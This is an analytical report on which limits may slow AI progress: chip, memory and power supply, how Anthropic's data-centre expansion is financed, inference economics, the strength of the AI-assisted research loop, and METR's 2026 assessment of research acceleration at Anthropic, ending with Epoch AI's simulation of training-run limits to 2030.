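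If power or buildings were the tightest limit, finished chips would pile up in warehouses. There is some delay between sale and use. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. But the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was down to weeks. Together with the sold-out memory suppliers, this points to chips rather than electricity as the tighter limit in 2025. However, the installation evidence comes from a single company. Sites with permits and a large grid connection are also much harder to find than empty land, so some places could easily be short of power even during a global chip shortage.

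By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. This could reflect a shortage of either chips or data centers with power, but not a surplus of both.

### Finance

Anthropic's expansion is a useful test of whether money runs out first, because the company committed to it while its revenue was still comparatively small. It announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the programme, much of it before revenue grew rapidly in 2026.

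About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. It borrows the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU system, has agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

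| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Broadcom's support is worth at most the 2.75-percentage-point difference between the A2 and B interest rates, because A2 lenders are also repaid first. At B's rate of 8.5%, the A2 debt would cost another $660 million a year in interest, about 1.4% of the $47 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic had passed by May 2026. The interest would therefore have been affordable without Broadcom. The terms of the deal don't show whether lenders would have supplied $30 billion at any reasonable rate without its support.

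The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and provide to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Borrowing comes to about $11 billion per gigawatt for the buildings and at most $34.5 billion for the TPUs. The total is close to the estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt that The Information quotes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

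Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. The case supports this for Anthropic, whose revenue was growing exceptionally fast and whose suppliers had strong balance sheets, but it is weaker evidence for companies without such backers. According to The Information's write-up of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three smaller cloud companies, the main bottleneck is capital rather than compute. Both views can be right, since lenders may reject a small cloud company and still compete to fund Anthropic.

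Spending on this scale is also getting harder to finance. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone could cost nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's data-centre page reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth in spending would then depend on borrowing or cash reserves, and lenders' confidence would matter more than it has so far.

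### Why memory limits writing and arithmetic limits reading

Memory is valuable because of how language models handle requests. A model first reads the whole input, then writes its answer one token at a time. While the model reads, the chip can load the parameters from memory once and use them on thousands of tokens together. While the model writes, the chip has to load them again for every new token, because each token depends on the one before. It must also load the key-value (KV) cache, a record of earlier tokens that saves the model from processing them again. A chip serving many users at once can use each load of the parameters for all of them, but each user needs a separate cache.

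Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) turns this into a simple model. A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the time for a job is the larger of the two:

time = max(computing time, data-moving time)

The worked example is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6, an open model that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. The rack can perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second in 4-bit arithmetic and move 576 terabytes a second to or from memory. Each of B simultaneous users sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

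1. **Reading takes about 1 millisecond of computing per user.** The parameters account for 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 FLOP, or about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, adds the rest.
2. **Writing takes another 0.5 milliseconds of computing per user.** Total computing time is therefore 1.5B milliseconds.
3. **Loading the parameters takes 869 milliseconds, however many users there are.** They fill 500 gigabytes, which takes 0.868 milliseconds to load, and the rack loads them once for each of the 1,000 output tokens and once for reading.
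4. **Loading the caches takes 0.5 milliseconds per user.** Total data-moving time is therefore 869 + 0.5B milliseconds.

The two times are equal when B is 869.

| Users | Computing time (ms) | Data-moving time (ms) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 435 | 653 | 1,087 | 400,000 | 920 |
| 870 | 1,305 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 766 |
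| 1,740 | 2,610 | 1,739 | 667,000 | 383 |

Memory bandwidth limits speed up to about 870 users, so adding users below that number barely slows answers. Above it, arithmetic becomes the limit, and extra users only make everyone's answers slower. Nvidia's newer GB300 rack can do 50% more arithmetic per second but has the same bandwidth, so it would be no faster below about 870 users.

The same figures explain why providers charge more for speed. With 100 users, each gets tokens about 40% faster than with 870, but the rack produces only a sixth as many tokens in total, so each token costs six times as much. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) works out this trade-off in more detail, also accounting for network bandwidth limits and communication delays.

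With 25,000-token inputs, Epoch AI's crossover, the point at which arithmetic becomes the limit, falls to about 130 users. This is because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length, while the cache grows only in proportion to it.

These crossovers are more useful for showing the mechanism than for describing a real rack. The article also gives the computing time for writing as 0.3 milliseconds per user, which would move the first crossover from 870 users to about 1,090. Real chips also fall short of their specifications. When Epoch AI calibrated the model against 111 test runs, the best fit was 65% of the stated arithmetic speed and 30% of the stated bandwidth. In the simple formula, those losses would raise the crossover to about 4,500 users.

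In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, which makes generating text about three times as fast when bandwidth is the limit. Dividing the data-moving time by three brings the crossover back down to near 550.

Agents strain memory more than the figure of 130 suggests. Epoch AI's example treats every request as new, but an agent's history grows only a little with each turn, and a provider can reuse the cache from the previous turn. This avoids most of the work of reading the input, but the whole cache must still be loaded to write each token. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations also strain HBM capacity, so providers have to move parts of the cache to slower storage. Faster and larger memory can therefore let providers run more agents even when arithmetic capacity grows more slowly, which fits the 4.6-fold and 2.6-fold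 increases.

### World supply and demand for tokens

After calibration, Epoch AI's full model gives about 400,000 output tokens a second for the GB200 rack. Extending this estimate to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 gives a world supply that falls fortyfold as inputs get longer, from 20 billion tokens a second for 8,000-token inputs to 6 billion for 25,000 and 0.5 billion for 128,000.

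The estimate counts only those two chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so counting every chip could raise supply to as much as 2.5 times the estimate. But it assumes that every counted chip is installed and serving customers around the clock, with none left for training or research, which makes it too high. The estimate is also only for Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that a frontier model such as GPT-5.5 is significantly larger.

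Nobody publishes world demand at a fixed model size and price, so Epoch AI relies on several rough substitutes. The table converts these to output tokens, using an assumed ratio of eight input tokens per output token for Google and for all providers.

| Basis of the estimate | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Tokens processed by Google | 0.13 billion |
| Tokens processed by all providers | about 0.6 billion |
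| All engineers who use AI daily, at the rate of Meta's employees | 0.2 billion |
| The same engineers, at the spending limit for some at Apple | 4 billion |

The published demand range of 0.2 to 4 billion comes from the last two rows, which both estimate what engineers might use. The top figure is based on a report that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI converted that limit to 25 million output tokens at Kimi's prices and applied it to roughly 14 million people. Engineers may not spend their full allowance, and most employers allow less.

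The estimate that demand grows about 10x a year is better supported, because both Google's traffic and the total for all providers grew at roughly that rate. But much of the increase may have come from small models or longer inputs. Prices also fell, which raises use even when customers' willingness to pay for a given service hasn't changed.

Epoch AI projected that supply would grow 3.4x a year, which would make the ratio of demand to supply rise 2.9x a year. With the later figure of 4.6x supply growth for agents, the ratio would rise 2.2x a year. Demand is catching up in both cases, but at the end of 2025 supply was ample for short requests and tight only for very long ones. A forecast of a general shortage based on these numbers therefore depends mostly on the growth rates.

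Direct signs of shortage have appeared since. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company's servers couldn't keep up. But usage limits are ambiguous evidence, because a provider would limit customers on flat-rate plans even if it had plenty of chips. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a customer who pays a flat $20 a month can easily use more computing than $20 buys. The 30% rise in rental prices is better evidence, because it shows what companies will pay for more capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still said demand exceeded supply.

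### Training runs, experiments and customers

A hardware shortage affects the largest training run, research experiments and service to customers in different ways.

The size of the largest training run depends mainly on how much computing power a developer can gather for a few months. The Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second per chip and 40% utilisation, it could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Grok 4, the largest training run in a summary by Epoch AI, used less than a quarter of that, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute used for frontier training runs has grown about 5x a year since 2020, while the largest site's computing power has grown only 3.3x a year since 2024. If both rates continue, developers will have to train for longer, link several sites or use their chips more efficiently.

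Developers can spread experiments over many smaller clusters and older chips, so the total compute set aside for research matters more than the compute at the largest single site.

Serving a model to customers depends on memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic. So does much of reinforcement learning (RL), because the model generates its practice attempts the same way it generates answers. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could therefore slow RL and agents more than pretraining, which processes whole texts at once.

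All three uses compete for the same chips, but so far the leading developers have been able to take chips from others. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since rented xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

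The two companies can't keep growing this way indefinitely. If they started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute each year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, and that spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

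## Testing whether AI research is limited by people, experiments or compute

Developers must divide their chips among research, customers and large training runs, and AI systems now do a growing part of the research. Automated research could speed up work on all five other candidates, but it also depends on them, because research agents need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. A forecaster needs to know whether automation would speed up progress once or keep speeding it up, and which shortage would end the speedup.

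### How better models speed up research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. Research raises algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Higher efficiency gives a more capable model for the same training compute, and that model speeds up the next round of research.

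They measure each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. (This is a different number from the elasticity of substitution.) Elasticities along a chain multiply, and those of separate chains add. With the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

a + b × c > 1

Here, *a* is the effect of existing discoveries on the rate of new ones, *b* is the effect of capability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1.

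If the total is 0.5, doubling algorithmic efficiency multiplies the flow of improvements by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Because the base has doubled, the percentage growth rate falls to 71% of what it was, and each further doubling takes longer. If the total is 1.2, the same doubling multiplies the flow by 2.3 and raises the growth rate by 15%, so the next doubling comes sooner.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In a model of this process, even fully automated research leads to accelerating growth only if the gains from better AI researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

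### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to real data by measuring capability with the ECI. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported speed-ups among AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents launched. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 15% gain per point would make research seven times as productive after one year, and a 9% gain would make it 3.3 times as productive.

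Since 9% is six-tenths of the threshold, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Such a loop can't sustain itself, but it can add a lot to progress while staff and compute keep growing. Each gain from those inputs brings a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. A developer could therefore double its rate of algorithmic progress with AI assistance and still be below the threshold.

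Both percentages are rough. The 15% depends on the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of growth in staff at leading developers (2–3x a year) and in AI chips (3.3x a year). If a third of research spending goes on salaries and the rest on compute, research effort has grown about 3x a year. Published estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole training process include 3.5x a year, which gives a return of 1.1 on a logarithmic scale, and 10x a year, which gives 2.1. If the true return were twice the one used in the calibration, the threshold would fall from 15% to 7.5%, below the current 9%.

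The 9% could also be too high. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. That rise is only about 3% per point over 14 ECI points, which would give the loop a strength of 0.2. METR saw reasons to think even these estimates were inflated. Its own staff, who knew that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

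So changing one input at a time moves the estimated strength from 0.2 to 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because they consider their result a back-of-the-envelope calculation and see evidence that each point's contribution has been rising.

### Where the loop can break

Even a strong loop can weaken as it runs, because AI makes some inputs abundant and leaves others scarce.

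| Input | How a shortage weakens the loop | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Agents write code quickly, but people still have to choose what to test | Staff at leading developers grew 2–3x a year in 2023–2025 |
| Experiment compute | Ideas wait for chips to test them | Experiments take most research compute |
| Inference compute | Developers can't run enough research agents | No public data |
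| Data | Better algorithms raise capability less | Most past improvements may have made data go further |
| Training compute | Some improvements pay off only in large runs | The largest runs have grown about 5x a year since 2020 |

Progress can also be limited by the parts of an algorithm that AI can't improve. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by a factor of 1.8, and improving it further can never cut the total by more than a factor of 2. Similarly, if a program uses half of a chip's arithmetic capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress is rapid on the parts AI is good at and then slows as the remaining parts become the main constraint.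 They expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as in making inference more efficient, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

Money can loosen some of these limits. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. This second loop already operates at individual companies, but it can't run faster than suppliers can deliver chips.

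### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, among others, on the possibility that experiment compute will hold back automated research. The dispute is about how well thinking can replace testing. Skilled researchers may be able to discard bad ideas early, design smaller trials and learn more from each one. If so, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute is high, and a large supply of automated researchers could make progress with few extra chips. If most ideas fail for reasons nobody can foresee, the elasticity is low, and adding researchers would only lengthen the wait for compute.

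In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. They reasoned that a company that shifts heavily towards compute when wages rise must be able to replace researchers with compute. Their findings were inconclusive. Total headcount is a poor guide to the number of researchers, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending among salaries, experiments and research agents.

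It is also unclear whether to measure experiment compute in absolute terms or relative to the largest training run, and the choice can determine whether compute appears to be getting more or less scarce. Suppose a developer's experiment compute triples in a year while its largest training run grows fivefold. If a useful experiment always takes the same number of FLOP, the developer can run three times as many. If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest run, because small trials miss improvements that depend on scale, the developer can run only 60% as many.

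Shrinking final training runs would do little to relieve such a shortage. One estimate for OpenAI in 2024 puts final runs at about 10% of its R&D compute, and estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, are similar. The other 90% covers all training that didn't directly shape a released model, so it could include large runs as well as small trials. Cancelling every final run would raise experiment compute by only about 11%. Any further increase would have to come from new chips or from chips now used to serve customers.

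A developer could test the elasticity directly by varying the compute available to comparable research teams. Restricting compute for a few months would be inexpensive and could settle more than another estimate based on wages and chip prices. The cuts would have to be large, because small ones have similar effects at different elasticities. Assuming equal weights, a team with the same staff and half its usual compute would make 67% of its usual progress at an elasticity of 0.5 and 73% at an elasticity of 2. With a tenth of its usual compute, it would make 18% and 43%. Assigning compute at random would keep the best researchers from ending up with the most chips. The developer would then have to check each team's improvements in a larger run, since a team with little compute might produce ideas that work only at small scale.

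### Limits on working in parallel

Even with more compute for experiments, research wouldn't speed up in proportion to the number of AI researchers. In the standard growth model that Cunningham and colleagues start from, the rate at which researchers produce improvements is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as many improvements in the same time, partly because they duplicate one another's work.

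Research is also slowed when experiments have to run in sequence. Suppose a project has ten experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last. If each takes two days to design and analyse and five days to run, the project takes 70 days. If AI does the design and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 52 days, and even if that work were instant, it would take 50. Running a hundred such projects in parallel would produce more results, but wouldn't shorten any of the projects.

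Increasing the number of researchers tenfold therefore helps less than making each researcher ten times as fast, and slow experiments reduce the benefit of faster researchers. Forecasts that count AI researchers by the number of copies a data centre can run leave out both limits, as well as the coordination problems that already hamper small teams of agents.

### What eight times as much code means

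In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this implies for research output, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Kwa assumes that before AI, a researcher spent half the day coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and discussing results. He also assumes that AI speeds up only the coding and that researchers divide their time to get the most done. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other elasticities give nearly the same answer.

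| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

In the first row, extra code soon loses its value, so researchers move most of their time to other work, and the amount of code can grow eightfold only if AI has made coding extremely fast. In the last row, code substitutes well for other work, so researchers code almost all day, and a modest speed-up is enough for eightfold growth. Kwa rules out an elasticity of zero, because extra code would then be useful only if other work grew in proportion, and the amount of code could at most double.

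The share of time spent coding matters much more than the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, an eightfold rise in code doubles research output if coding took a third of the time before AI, and raises it 4.3-fold if coding took 70%. Kwa chose 50% as roughly the middle of what people he asked found reasonable, and he acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary the share.

A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, a value within that range, leaves a 4.4-fold rise. If AI also helps less with the most important code, research output rises only 1.8- to 2.1-fold. Some of the new code is barely useful, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and people may write it because coding with AI is fun. Allowing for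 these problems, Kwa estimates about 2.5x.

That is the rise in each researcher's output, not in the pace of progress. To estimate the pace, Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, a 2.8-fold rise in labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold rise. This kind of formula sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at exactly 1, so using it assumes an answer to the dispute about experiments.

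### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the set-up. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents.

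METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR put progress on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. If training compute accounted for half of the earlier progress, close to what Ho and colleagues estimated for the field, and kept contributing at the same rate, everything else must have improved 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

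Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

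The next table compares these figures with estimates of how much faster individuals work. *My picture of the present in AI* predates Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports the September estimate, which comes from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the estimate from the Haiku 5.5 system card.

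| Estimate | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Speed of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6x |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | Output per researcher | about 2.5x |
| Anthropic staff polls, October | Self-reported productivity | up to 12x |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | Pace of progress | at least 1.5x |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Pace of progress | 1.7x |
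| METR, October | Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9x |

METR treated the 12x figure as very weak evidence because employees had answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. By Greenblatt's formula, a true twelvefold rise in labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast if compute stayed the same. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's previous risk report, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

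### Whether the benchmark scores can bear the conclusion

The 1.9x depends on which models are included. According to Bot Mutiny, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. For a forecast of the best score by any company, 1.4 is more relevant, since a single developer can double its pace by catching up.

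Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress. A jump adds a fixed number of points once, while a faster trend adds more every year, so the two lead to very different forecasts. METR also had scores for unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz argues that a single jump no longer fits the data once these models are included, and they help explain why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku card. But the case for a lasting change in the trend then rests partly on a few models that outsiders can't test.

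The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, where Cunningham and colleagues expect AI-assisted research to advance first, possibly with little effect on the wider economy. METR warned that its measure could overstate real improvement because of this bias, and because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The measure could also understate the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. The measurement problem is growing, judging by the title of METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

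### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but called this number very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's share of that acceleration below half. He argues that faster researchers need more chips to test their ideas, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% would leave AI's direct share at 44%.

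METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which doesn't answer an objection about research compute. But if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also deserves credit for part of their effect. Tadepalli instead calculates how much faster progress would be if AI improved but research compute didn't grow. That calculation is more useful to a forecaster worried about a chip shortage, and it gives a smaller acceleration than METR's share suggests.

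### The search for a bottleneck

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also denied a small number of METR's requests for data.

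The finding is compatible with a chip shortage. METR was looking for limits that would stop progress, and a company can be short of compute all year and still improve its models quickly. Anthropic could also rent capacity from competitors, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen if every developer tried to expand research at the same rate.

The interviews suggest that AI replaces human judgement less than any other part of research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. In April, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview had likewise described the gains as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), researchers were reporting "signs of life" by October in autonomous work on the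 most important parts of training. If agents learn to choose experiments as well as run them, research would be limited less by people and would need more compute for experiments.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. The redactions included METR's analysis of several bottlenecks. METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, even though METR's view on this question kept changing.

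Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the redactions, because details of what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish, in the following weeks, its own analysis of the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues say the most useful figures would be the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the company, the division of research spending between staff, data, experiments and agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They think companies could safely publish such totals. The division of spending would be especially informative, since a rising share for experiments despite falling compute prices would suggest that AI researchers can't easily replace experiments.

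## Estimating which limit is reached first and how much it would slow progress

METR's search for a bottleneck covered one company and the next 12 months. A forecast for the whole industry has to compare limits that come in different units, such as gigawatts of power, numbers of chips and tokens of text. The procedure has five steps:

1. Convert each limit into the same unit. For training, that is the largest run the limit would allow, in FLOP. For serving customers, it is tokens per second from a model of fixed size.
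2. Project the supply of each input and the demand for it, with a range for both.
3. Calculate each crossing date, on which demand overtakes supply.
4. Draw values from the ranges thousands of times and count how often each limit comes first.
5. Adjust for substitution, since developers can often replace a scarce input, and for shared causes, since one event can hold back several inputs at once.

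A study that Epoch AI published in August 2024 is a good example of this kind of estimate. Epoch AI examined whether the compute used for the largest training runs could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. The largest runs would then use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Epoch AI concluded that such runs would probably be feasible, and expected power to be the first limit reached, followed by the supply of chips.

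### Converting power, chips, data and latency into FLOP

The table gives the study's 80% ranges for 2030.

| Limit | Supply or delay | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
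| Latency | 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Chip supply is the easiest limit to convert into FLOP. An H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in 8-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI assumed that training would achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 16 million H100s running for six months would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. To project supply, Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow by 30–100% a year, that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last, and that one developer would get a share of the total. Its central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

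An H100 needs about 1,700 watts, counting its share of servers, networking and cooling. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much computing per watt by 2030, so 16 million H100-equivalents would need about 7 gigawatts. It projected that American data centres would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90, with other uses taking 60 and leaving 30 for AI. If the largest developer controlled a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts. No single site was likely to offer that much, so the developer would have to spread the run over several. The links between sites would have to carry every update to the model, but fibre is cheap compared with chips, and Epoch AI didn't expect the links to be a tighter limit than power.

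For data, the 6ND rule and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter give a training compute of 0.3D², where D is the number of tokens. The highest estimate of the usable stock, which includes images and video, is about 50 times the lowest. Because the number of tokens is squared, the training runs these estimates allow differ in compute by a factor of more than 2,500.

Latency sets a minimum training time however many chips a developer owns. A model trains on one batch of tokens after another, and it has to finish updating its parameters on one batch before it starts the next. Each batch must pass through the network's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, with four large multiplications per layer in each direction. On the hardware of 2024, a multiplication took at least 13.7 microseconds: 4.5 for the calculation itself and 9.2 for the chips in a server to share the results.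 Eight of them take about 110 microseconds. The minimum training time is then:

time = delay per layer × number of layers × (training tokens ÷ tokens per batch)

Epoch AI estimated that the largest model that could finish training in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and train on 14 quadrillion tokens, using about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. In batches of 60 million tokens, it would have to process about 233 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, enough for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds per layer. In practice, runs of that size need chips in many servers to work on the same layer, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

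Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they barely increase what the model learns per step. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, as the study assumes, a training run with ten times the compute takes at least 4.6 times as long at a fixed batch size. Even so, the low end of the range for the latency limit is 15 times the compute of the run projected for 2030, so this limit matters mainly for forecasts beyond 2030.

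### Simulating which limit comes first

The lowest central estimate is a poor guide to the combined limit, because a training run needs every input and any of them might fall short. Epoch AI therefore drew its assumptions from ranges and correlated some of them. For example, it gave growth in data-centre power and growth in chip output a correlation of 0.5, since investors who pay for one also pay for the other. It gave training time and the pace of chip improvement a correlation of −0.7, since developers have more reason to train for longer when they gain little by waiting for better chips.

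A simplified version of the simulation gives each limit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale that matches its published range, uses the multi-site range for power, and treats the four limits as independent. Power is the first limit reached in roughly 60% of draws, chips and data in roughly 20% each, and latency in fewer than 1%. The lowest of the four limits has a median of about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the median for power alone. All four limits allow a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about a third of draws. Giving power and chips a correlation of 0.5 raises that share by about five percentage points.

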